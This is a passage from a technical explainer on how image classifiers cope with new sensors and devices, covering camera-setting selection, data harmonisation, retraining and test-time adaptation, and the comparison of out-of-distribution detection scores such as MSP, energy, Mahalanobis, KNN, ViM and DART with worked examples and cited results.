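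### Choosing better camera settings

Better camera settings can preserve information that later processing could not recover. In the ImageNet-ES experiments, ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of photographs of those pictures taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual settings, it reached 80.1%. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, scored 83.8% at those settings, compared with 79.1% for a network over 100 times larger using automatic exposure.

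But Baek and colleagues found the best settings by checking accuracy on the test photographs, which requires correct labels that a deployed camera doesn't have. The scenes were also flat, glowing screens, with no shadows and no depth for a wide aperture to blur, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that real objects interact with light differently. Automatic exposure may have performed unusually badly on this scene, since it did worse than the 50.2% average over the 27 manual settings, some of which gave accuracies below 10%. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, photograph objects instead of a screen, under controlled light and at many combinations of shutter speed, ISO and aperture.

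A method called Lens chooses the settings without labels. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, have the camera photograph a scene at several settings and run the classifier on every photograph. Lens keeps the one with the highest top softmax value:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \max_{k}\ \text{softmax}(f(x_p))_k,$$

where $x_p$ is the photograph taken at setting $p$ and $f(x_p)$ is the classifier's list of logits. On ImageNet-ES, this raised ResNet-50 from 32.1% under automatic exposure to 78.6%. The researchers also built ImageNet-ES Diverse, for which they printed 1,000 pictures on plastic banners and photographed them under six lighting arrangements. There, Lens raised ResNet-50 from 17.6% to 43.3%.

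Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, too long for a moving scene. Keeping only the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds cuts this to 0.16 seconds. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, the faster version nearly matched the full version on the glowing screens (73.7% against 73.8%) but scored lower on the printed banners (25.1% against 34.6%). The short exposures probably collected too little light from the banners.

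A later study casts doubt on the advantage over automatic exposure. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways, with small or large prints and with the lens zoomed out or in. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog). The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, in per cent. The last column counts a picture as correct if the best setting for that picture and classifier, chosen in hindsight, gave the right answer.

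| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print, zoomed out | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, zoomed out | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Four scale models | 62.5 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

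Lens beat automatic exposure by 20.6 points on the original photographs but fell slightly behind it in all four new set-ups. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original automatic exposures looked dark and blurry. They suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for a large white background and left the small picture in the middle too dark, but they could not check this without the uncropped originals. Their lights, camera and lens also differed from the original ones. With 20 pictures and four objects, the small deficits for Lens are uncertain, but the loss of its 20-point lead is less likely to be due to chance.

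The last column suggests that better camera control could still help, but it overstates how much. Yuan and colleagues photographed each model at 288 manual settings under each of three lighting arrangements, so a classifier got credit for a scene if it was right on any of 288 attempts. With that many attempts, some right answers will be lucky. Lens has to pick one photograph without access to the correct label, and it picks badly whenever the classifier is confident and wrong.

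### Harmonising data between devices

When nobody can change the capture, software can convert data from a new device to the scale of the old one. This is called harmonisation. The simplest version matches the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the pixel values:

$$x' = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{new}}).$$

In the earlier example, the old scanner records healthy tissue at 120 and fluid at 60, while the new one records them at 60 and 20. If each set of scans is half healthy tissue and half fluid, the old scanner's values have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, and the new scanner's have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The formula correctly converts the new scanner's 60 to 120 and its 20 to 60.

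Now suppose the new clinic has so far scanned only healthy people, so its values all lie close to 60. The formula moves their mean to 90 and stretches their small random differences until the standard deviation is 30. About half of the values for healthy tissue then lie closer to the old scanner's value for fluid than to its value for healthy tissue. This happens because the formula adjusts for a difference between the patients as if it were a difference between the scanners.

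Harmonisation of this kind needs no labels, but it needs data from both devices with a similar mix of subjects. Paired captures remove the need for a similar mix, because both devices record the same tissue. Neither kind of data can recover information that the new device never recorded. For example, if the device stores every value above 200 as 200, no formula can tell those values apart.

More elaborate methods match the whole distribution of brightness, or train a translator like those in *ImageNet-sES* to convert new images to the old style. A translator can correct differences that vary across the image, but it can also add features that weren't in the original or remove ones that were. False colours do little harm in a training picture of a goldfish, but in a medical scan a false texture could look like disease, or a translator trained mostly on healthy tissue could smooth away a small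 tumour.

### Training on several sensors

A developer can also train the model on unaltered images from several devices, so that features specific to one device are less useful. In *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026) tested this with event cameras in a driving simulator. They recorded the same routes at 14 sensor settings, which differed in the threshold for triggering an event, the delay before a pixel can register another event, and the field of view. They trained some vehicle detectors on the default setting alone and others on seven settings that included the extremes of each range.

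The table gives average precision, a score out of 100, for the better of their two detectors.

| Setting changed from the default | Among the seven training settings | Trained on the default only | Trained on seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| Threshold raised from 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | No | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Field of view widened from 90° to 160° | Yes | 7.1 | 17.6 |
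| Field of view widened from 90° to 135° | No | 32.1 | 41.3 |
| All changed, with unequal thresholds for brightening and darkening | No | 30.9 | 37.3 |

Training on seven settings improved one detector's score at every setting, including those absent from training, but lowered the other detector's score by 1.5 points at the default setting. Large losses remained even at settings used in training. At a threshold of 1.0, many brightness changes produce no event, and at 160° the vehicles look small and distorted, so some of the information needed to find them is missing or hard to use.

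Every test setting lay within the range covered by training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a threshold of 1.5. It also used no real event cameras. Saha and colleagues note that a real camera's threshold can drift during use and that simulators don't reproduce such imperfections.

Outside a simulator, the main difficulty is getting labelled data from each device. Paired captures reduce the labelling work, because one label applies to every recording of the same subject. The data from each device also needs a similar mix of classes, or the model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

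### Retraining for a new device

If the new device arrives after training, developers can collect labelled examples from it and continue training, as with the retinal model. Training only on the new examples can damage performance on the old device, because each update changes weights that the old images also rely on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Rehearsal counters it by mixing stored examples from the old device into the new training, so that the model minimises

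$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}},$$

where each $L$ is the average error on one device's examples and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old device.

The mixture of old and new data matters when the new set is small. With the retinal study's 877 old scans and 152 new ones, drawing scans at random would make only 15% of the training examples new. Drawing half from each device would show the model each new scan almsix times as often as each old one. The model might then memorise individual new scans and any peculiarities of those patients.

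Rehearsal needs labels for the new device and permission to keep the old data. A hospital may have to delete patients' scans or be unable to share them with the developer. Keeping a small sample is easier, but it may not include a rare disease. The model can then become worse at recognizing that disease while its average accuracy on the old device hardly changes. Developers therefore have to test the updated model on both devices, with enough cases of each important class.

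### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation avoids labels altogether. The simplest kind replaces the stored averages in batch normalisation with averages from the incoming images. In the earlier example of a flat wall, noise raised a filter's mean output from 9 to 13. If the layer subtracts 13 instead of 9, the next layer again receives values centred on 0. To keep a small batch from having too much influence, the layer can use a weighted average of the two:

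$$\mu = \frac{N\mu_{\text{train}} + n\mu_{\text{batch}}}{N + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the batch and $N$ sets how much to trust the stored value. With $N = 16$ and $n = 48$, the layer would subtract 12.

This method needs a batch of images from the new device with roughly the same mix of classes as the training data. Suppose a filter averages 10 on pictures of dogs and 0 on everything else, and half the training pictures were dogs, so the stored mean is 5. If a camera at a kennel sends a batch of only dogs, the batch mean is 10, and subtracting it gives about 0 for every picture. The filter's evidence for "dog" disappears. Most transformers have no stored batch statistics, so the method doesn't apply to them.

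Entropy minimisation goes further and changes some of the model's weights. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. TENT, a well-known version, adjusts the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers to reduce the average entropy on incoming images. The hope is that confident predictions tend to be correct, so that making predictions more confident also makes them more accurate.

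But confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In the earlier example with three classes, doubling the logits reduces the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 but doesn't change the chosen class. In the worst case, the model assigns every image to the same class with a probability of 1, which gives the lowest possible entropy, 0, but makes the predictions useless. A long run of images from one class, or a few very bad batches, can move a model toward this outcome.

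In the Lens study, Baek and colleagues tried two ways of updating normalisation statistics, as well as TENT, on photographs taken with automatic exposure. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and test set | No adaptation | Statistics, first method | Statistics, second method | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES | 39.2 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES Diverse | 13.1 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
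| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet-ES Diverse | 19.9 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

All three methods reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs but increased it on the printed banners. They reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the same banners. An operator without labels can't tell whether accuracy has risen or fallen. Adaptation also hurt performance in the *SysNoise* decoder tests, where the shift was very small.

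### Corrections that hide a fault

Harmonisation and test-time adaptation can make a new device's data look familiar to a detector while the model's accuracy stays low. Suppose the old device's pixel values have a standard deviation of 30, nearly all of it from the subject. A faulty new device records the subject with a standard deviation of 6 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 8. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$. A detector that checks the spread of the pixel values would flag the drop from 30 to 10.

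Harmonisation multiplies the new values by 3, which restores the spread to 30 and removes the low contrast that would have let the detector flag the image. It also enlarges the subject's contribution to 18 and the noise to 24, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 0.75 and the model receives an image that is mostly noise.

Updating batch normalisation does the same inside the network. Each layer subtracts the new mean and divides by the new spread, so its outputs have the mean and spread that later layers were trained on. A detector that compares these with their training values finds almost no difference, however noisy the images are. Other signs may remain, such as an unusual relationship between two filters.

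Entropy minimisation can stop a detector that flags low confidence from flagging an input. In the example with three classes, doubling the logits raised the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the prediction before the change but accept it afterwards, although the chosen class is the same. Lens creates a similar problem because it selects the most confident of up to 27 photographs. A threshold set on single photographs would be too lenient for the ones Lens selects.

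Engineers can keep this evidence by running the detector on the original data with a frozen copy of the model and recording how large a correction each device needs. In the example, the factor of 3 is itself a warning, but it doesn't show whether the model still works. A device that recorded the subject with a standard deviation of 10 and almost no noise would need the same factor, and its corrected images would be nearly as good as the old ones. To tell the two devices apart, engineers need to measure the noise or test the model on labelled images from each.

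## Scores computed from the model's outputs and features

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can use two sets of numbers from a frozen classifier. The second-to-last layer outputs the features $\phi(x)$, often one or two thousand values that describe the image. The last layer combines them into the logits, $\ell = W\phi(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class. Most scores based on these numbers can be computed without retraining the classifier or changing its predictions.

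### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Higher means more familiar. It costs nothing, because the classifier computes it anyway, but it depends only on the differences between logits.

The energy score also uses their overall level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{\ell_k}.$$

A higher score again means a more familiar image. The energy is the negative of this score, so familiar images have low energy. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 2.41, while −5, −6 and −7 give −4.59, even though both sets have the same softmax probabilities. The score lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\ln K$, so it mostly reflects the strength of the evidence for the leading class.

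The overall level of an image's logits is not always informative. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Training therefore doesn't directly keep the logits of familiar images high, and the energy score works much better on some networks than on others.

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives three scans of the same patient, whose correct diagnosis is class 1. The first scan is clear. The second is a low-contrast copy of the first, which halves the logits. The third comes from another device, whose images have a texture that resembles a sign of class 2.

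| Scan | Logits | Predicted class | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5, 1, 0 | 1 (right) | 0.976 | 5.02 |
| Low-contrast copy | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 (right) | 0.82 | 2.70 |
| Other device | 1, 6, 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0.99 | 6.01 |

With a threshold of 0.9 for MSP or 4 for energy, the detector flags the low-contrast copy, which the classifier got right, and accepts the scan the classifier got wrong. The misread scan scores higher than the clear one on both measures, so any threshold that flags the misread scan also flags the clear one.

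Confidence can indicate that the evidence is weak or that two classes are close. Strong but false evidence goes undetected because the logits don't show whether the pattern that produced them was a disease or a scanner artefact.

ODIN tries to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images in two steps. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, and finds the small change to each pixel that would raise the top probability:

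$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \ln \max_k \text{softmax}(\ell(x)/T)_k\right).$$

It then runs the network on the altered image $\tilde{x}$ and takes the largest softmax value at the same temperature as the score. A higher score means a more familiar image. The method relies on the alteration raising the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

At a high temperature, all the probabilities are close to $1/K$, and the ranking of inputs depends on how far each input's top logit exceeds its average logit. Before ODIN alters the pixels, the three scans would score 0.3343, 0.3338 and 0.3346 at $T = 1{,}000$, so the misread scan still ranks first. ODIN also has two settings, $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and values tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may work badly on another.

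### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, in units of their normal variation. The developer runs the training set through the network once and computes the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. Subtracting the class mean from each training image's features leaves the variation within classes, which gives a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score is

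$$D_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c),$$

and higher means more unfamiliar.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1. An image that differs from the nearest class mean by 4 in the first feature has a distance of 16/4 = 4. An image that differs by 4 in the second has a distance of 16/1 = 16, because familiar images rarely vary that much in the second feature.

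The formula treats each class as a Gaussian distribution of the same shape and size, and the distances are misleading if that is wrong. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 along some direction and another, equally common class has a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. An image 3 units from the first class's mean along that direction has a distance of 9/5 = 1.8, which looks ordinary, although the image is three standard deviations out for that class. An image 6 units from the second class's mean is only two standard deviations out, but its distance is 36/5 = 7.2.

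The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, using the mean and covariance of all the training features together. This removes the part of the distance that doesn't depend on class. It was designed to detect unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones.

Nearest-neighbour distance, usually called KNN, assumes no particular shape. It scales each feature list to length 1, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

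$$D_{k}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A larger distance to the training images means a more unfamiliar input. Measuring the distance to, say, the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making a whole region look familiar. But if a rare disease has only 20 training scans, the 50th neighbour of any scan of that disease must belong to another class, so the detector may flag the patients for whom the developer had least data.

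### ReAct and ViM

ReAct corrects the features before computing a score from the logits. It replaces every feature above a limit $c$ with $c$, recomputes the logits and takes their energy:

$$S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}\big(W \min(\phi(x), c) + b\big).$$

Higher means more familiar. The developer sets $c$ at a high percentile of the features on familiar images.

The method relies on unfamiliar images producing a few abnormally large features. Suppose a logit is the sum of ten features. A familiar image has a value of 1 for each, which gives a logit of 10, and an unfamiliar one has a single 8 and nine values of 0.2, which gives 9.8. Capping each feature at 1.5 leaves the familiar image's logit at 10 and lowers the unfamiliar one's to 3.3. If the network doesn't produce such large values, the cap either changes nothing or reduces the features of familiar images.

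ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the features and the logits. Features of training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. ViM finds the main directions of variation and measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of an image's features that lies outside them. It turns this length into an additional logit and computes the softmax probability of that logit:

$$\ell_0 = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad D_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

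Higher means more unfamiliar. The constant $\alpha$ makes the additional logit as large, on average, as the top logit on training images.

Suppose the average top logit is 5 and the average of $r$ is 2, so $\alpha$ is 2.5. If the clear scan has $r = 1.6$, its additional logit is 4 and its ViM score is 0.26. If the misread scan has $r = 4$, its additional logit is 10 and its score is 0.98, so ViM detects the error that MSP and energy missed. But if the other device's texture moves the features only along directions in which they normally vary, the misread scan might have $r = 2$ and a score of 0.27, almost the same as the clear scan's.

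### Ensembles, and what each score costs

An ensemble contains several networks trained separately for the same task. One measure of their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions:

$$D_{\text{ens}}(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

A higher score means the input is more unfamiliar. If two networks give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. The five copies of the retinal segmentation network disagreed about a scan from a new machine, as in the first example. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same false cue and agree on the wrong answer.

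The resources these methods need differ by several orders of magnitude. The table estimates them for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and about 26 million weights and performs about 4 billion multiplications per image. The estimates assume ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

| Score | Numbers to store | Additional work per image |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | None | Almost none |
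| ODIN | Two settings | One backward and one more forward pass, roughly tripling the total |
| ReAct | One limit | The last layer again, about 2 million multiplications |
| Mahalanobis | About 6 million | About 6 million multiplications |
| ViM | Up to about 4 million | Up to about 4 million multiplications |
| KNN | 2.6 billion, or about 10 GB | 2.6 billion multiplications for a full search |
| Ensemble of five | About 100 million more weights | Four more forward passes |

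A developer can reduce the memory and computation KNN needs by storing only a sample of the training images or using an approximate search. The storage for the Mahalanobis distance doesn't grow with the size of the training set.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance fails on some networks

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the Mahalanobis distance works well on one network and badly on another. It compares two transformers on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images whose creators removed any that showed familiar classes. The distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% on a transformer with 84.5% classification accuracy, but 58.2% on SwinV2-B, whose accuracy is 87.1%.

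The researchers traced the problem to the length of the feature list, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. If the features of each class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all images of a class would have features of similar length. On SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short features got small distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar ones.

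The same fault explains some failures on very simple images. A black or single-colour picture produces little activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of synthetic images and counted a failure whenever the detector accepted at least 10% of a set as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of the 17 sets with a SwinV2 network and on 14 with another transformer. A camera with a blocked lens could produce frames like some of these images.

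Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. With this change, the method failed on none of the 17 sets with either network. The classes also became more similar in shape on SwinV2-B, where a measure of how much each class's variance differed from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The measure stayed at 0.05 on the transformer that had worked well from the start.

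The table gives FPR95 in per cent (lower is better) for three of the 44 networks tested, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Average of 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.4 | 46.5 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 35.5 | 33.7 | 95.9 | 53.0 |
| Energy with ReAct | 30.9 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 51.0 |
| KNN | 40.0 | 54.3 | 67.8 | 48.9 |
| ViM | 35.7 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.9 |
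| Mahalanobis | 41.6 | 25.7 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 26.7 | 28.3 | 52.0 | 34.9 |

Mahalanobis++ improved on the original distance for 41 of the 44 networks, and ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are two of the three exceptions. It was the best of all the methods for 30 networks. On this ResNet-50, the energy score did slightly worse than random guessing, which would accept 95% of unfamiliar images at this threshold.

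Dividing a feature vector by its length also discards the length. The vectors (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) both become (0.6, 0.8). If a low-contrast copy of an image halves every feature, Mahalanobis++ gives the copy the same score as the original. That is useful if the classifier still labels the copy correctly, but the detector will miss a fault that only shrinks the feature vector.

Results for TV-OOD, a newer method, show how much a comparison can depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small layer to a trained classifier and training it to separate familiar images from outliers. When trained with a large collection of outliers, TV-OOD had the lowest FPR95 on all four combinations of network and dataset. Without the collection, its FPR95 on one network was 46.0%, compared with 28.7% for ViM, but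 on another network trained on the same tens of thousands of small photographs, it was 41.6%, compared with 51.5% for ViM.

### Why a more accurate classifier may be worse at detection

Comparisons between networks usually change the architecture and the training method together. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture fixed by testing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each version with eight unfamiliar datasets. The datasets ranged from objects similar to the ImageNet classes, through textures and wildlife, to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

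Accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across the 56 versions, although developers often assume that a more accurate classifier will also be better at detection. The rank correlation between them was 0.04, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together and 0 that they were unrelated. It was 0.38 among versions less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly, and −0.08 among the more accurate ones. The less accurate group consists mainly of networks trained to resist deliberately altered images, so the positive correlation may reflect that training more than accuracy itself.

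Individual versions show the problem more clearly. The AUROC figures below are averages over all the detectors and datasets.

| Training method | Classification accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A1 | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| timm A1h | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

The two timm versions, named after a software library, differ by 0.01 points in accuracy but by 9 points in AUROC. The most accurate version in the study, TorchVision 2, has one of the lowest average AUROCs.

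Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four versions to find out why. MixUp trains a network on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture onto another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right class a little below 1.

All three compressed the features. The features varied less between images and were shorter, and their variation was concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers measured that concentration with the participation ratio,

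$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main directions. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero also rose more than a hundredfold.

Compression brings the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. Label smoothing can have this effect. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the right class's logit rises further above the others. If the target is instead 0.9 for the right class, with the remaining 0.1 shared among the other 999 classes, the loss is lowest when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.9 \times 999/0.1) \approx 9.1$. Training then penalises any larger difference, so the clearest familiar images can't stand out as much.

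The effect on detection was large. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals, with detection based on either the largest logit or ReAct.

| Training method | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct accepted about half as many unfamiliar images as the simpler score on the original network, but more than the simpler score on TorchVision 2. ReAct clips large features in a way designed around the original network. The pattern of those features was different in TorchVision 2, so the clipping no longer suited it.

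An analysis of variance supports the same explanation. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but its rank varied widely between networks. GRAM, which compares correlations among features at many layers with those seen in training, also ranked highly and varied less. For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend GRAM, KNN or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

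Krumpl and colleagues' ranking applies only to ResNet-50. ASH, which removes weak features and rescales the rest, was among their top methods, but a version of it accepted 90.7% of unfamiliar images on average across the 44 networks in the *Mahalanobis++* comparison. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four transformers as a check and again found that higher accuracy didn't bring better detection.

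The study also tested whether each detector responds to unfamiliar images or to images that are hard for the classifier. The table gives AUROC as a percentage across the 56 versions.

| Groups to separate | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
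| Correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

MSP often scores a difficult familiar image like an unfamiliar one, while GRAM almost always scores easy and difficult familiar images alike. GRAM is therefore no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. A hospital would do better with MSP for catching wrong diagnoses on its existing scanner, and with GRAM for detecting scans that show something outside the training data. It could also run both.

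### Setting a threshold and moving it to another device

Developers normally set the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs held out of training. To accept 95% of familiar inputs with the energy score, for example, they could score 1,000 held-out scans and flag any input that scores at or below the 50th lowest. Training scans are unsuitable because the network has fitted them too closely, and with KNN each one would also count as its own nearest neighbour.

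The number of held-out scans limits how precisely the threshold controls false alarms. The true false-alarm rate typically falls within about 0.7 percentage points of the intended 5% with 1,000 scans, and within about 2 points with 100.

The rejection rate can also vary widely between classes even when it is 5% overall. On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rejected familiar test images from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, while Mahalanobis++ rejected images from 728. Müller and Hein take the wider spread as a sign of a better fit, since a perfect model of the features would reject images from all classes equally.

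A new device can shift the scores and make an old threshold unsuitable. Suppose that energy scores on device A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the mean is 5.0 for familiar scans and 3.5 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 4.01 flags 5% of familiar scans and accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones.

If device B shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays at 0.96 because the order of the scores does not change. The errors at the old threshold, however, change considerably.

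| Device | Familiar scans flagged | Unfamiliar scans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B, with scores 0.6 lower | 26% | 3% |
| B, with scores 0.6 higher | 0.4% | 56% |

Staff would probably notice the extra false alarms in the second row. They would be less likely to notice the failure in the third row, where the detector rarely raises an alarm and misses more than half of the unfamiliar scans.

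Setting a new threshold on scans from device B restores the false-alarm rate, but it treats those scans as acceptable even if the model misreads them. The retinal model gave wrong referrals for 54 of 116 patients on the unfamiliar Heidelberg machine. A threshold that accepted 95% of those scans would accept at least 111, including at least 49 with wrong referrals. The developer therefore needs labelled scans from the new device to check the model's accuracy before changing the threshold.

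Sometimes the order of the scores changes too, and then no threshold restores the detector's performance. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same strong software corruptions to familiar and unfamiliar images. On an ImageNet classifier, the AUROC of ViM fell from 87.6% on clean images to 30.3%, and that of KNN from 75.9% to 37.8%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Both methods compare new features with stored features from clean training images, and the corruption had moved the new features away from the stored ones. ODIN, which stores no training features, fell only from 81.9% to 80.0%. With a classifier of small photographs, the AUROC of ViM and KNN fell but stayed above 60%, so the reversal doesn't always happen. Real devices may also alter images less than these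 corruptions do.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the stored training features with estimates from the incoming images. Their method, DART, keeps one running average of features that look familiar and another of features that look unfamiliar. If an image's features lie at distances $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ from these averages, its score is

$$S_{\text{DART}}(x) = \frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}},$$

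averaged over several layers, and higher means more familiar. DART uses MSP to divide the first batch into two groups and its own score for later batches, updating the averages each time. On the corrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was 89.1%.

In the main tests, half of every batch was unfamiliar, which suits a method that has to estimate both averages. The rule that divides each batch always produces two groups, even if every image is familiar. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can make the estimates unstable, although they report reliable results with only 1% unfamiliar images once the averages have been initialized well. A clinic with a newly installed scanner may have no unfamiliar scans in its first batches, so it couldn't count on good initial estimates.

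## Scores computed from the input alone

A detector can measure only the input, without using the deployed classifier. This lets it work with any model, including one whose logits and features the operator can't access, and developers can build it without labels. But its score can't show whether an unusual property of the input affects the classifier's answer.

### Image statistics and reconstruction error

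The simplest scores are properties such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise. A monitor for runway images, described later, uses four such properties. To estimate noise, a program can subtract neighbouring pixels in flat parts of an image and divide the standard deviation of the differences by $\sqrt{2}$. If images from the old camera usually give 14 to 18 levels, the program can flag anything outside that range. A noisier camera gives values above the range, and a camera with stronger noise reduction gives values below it.

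Each statistic covers one property, so a check on noise would miss a change in filter colours. The scene also affects the result, since fog lowers contrast just as a failing sensor does.

An autoencoder learns from the training images what to check. It compresses an image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from that list. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$D_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2,$$

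and higher means more unfamiliar, because the network has only learned to rebuild images like those in its training set.

Suppose an autoencoder reproduces smooth shapes but no fine texture, and the texture in the training images has a variance of 16. The average squared error per pixel is then 16. Adding independent noise with a variance of 9 raises the error to 25. Smoothing an image enough to halve the texture's standard deviation lowers the error to 4, so the smoothed image looks more familiar than the training images.

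Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, found this pattern with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a probability distribution. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on digitally corrupted copies. As Gaussian noise increased from the mildest to the strongest of five levels, the AUROC rose from 64.2% to 97.9%. With Gaussian blur, it fell from 43.0% to 10.2%, so the detector usually ranked the most blurred images as more familiar than clean ones. Their score also included a term for how unusual the encoding was, so reconstruction error may not explain the whole pattern.

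### Likelihood under a normalising flow

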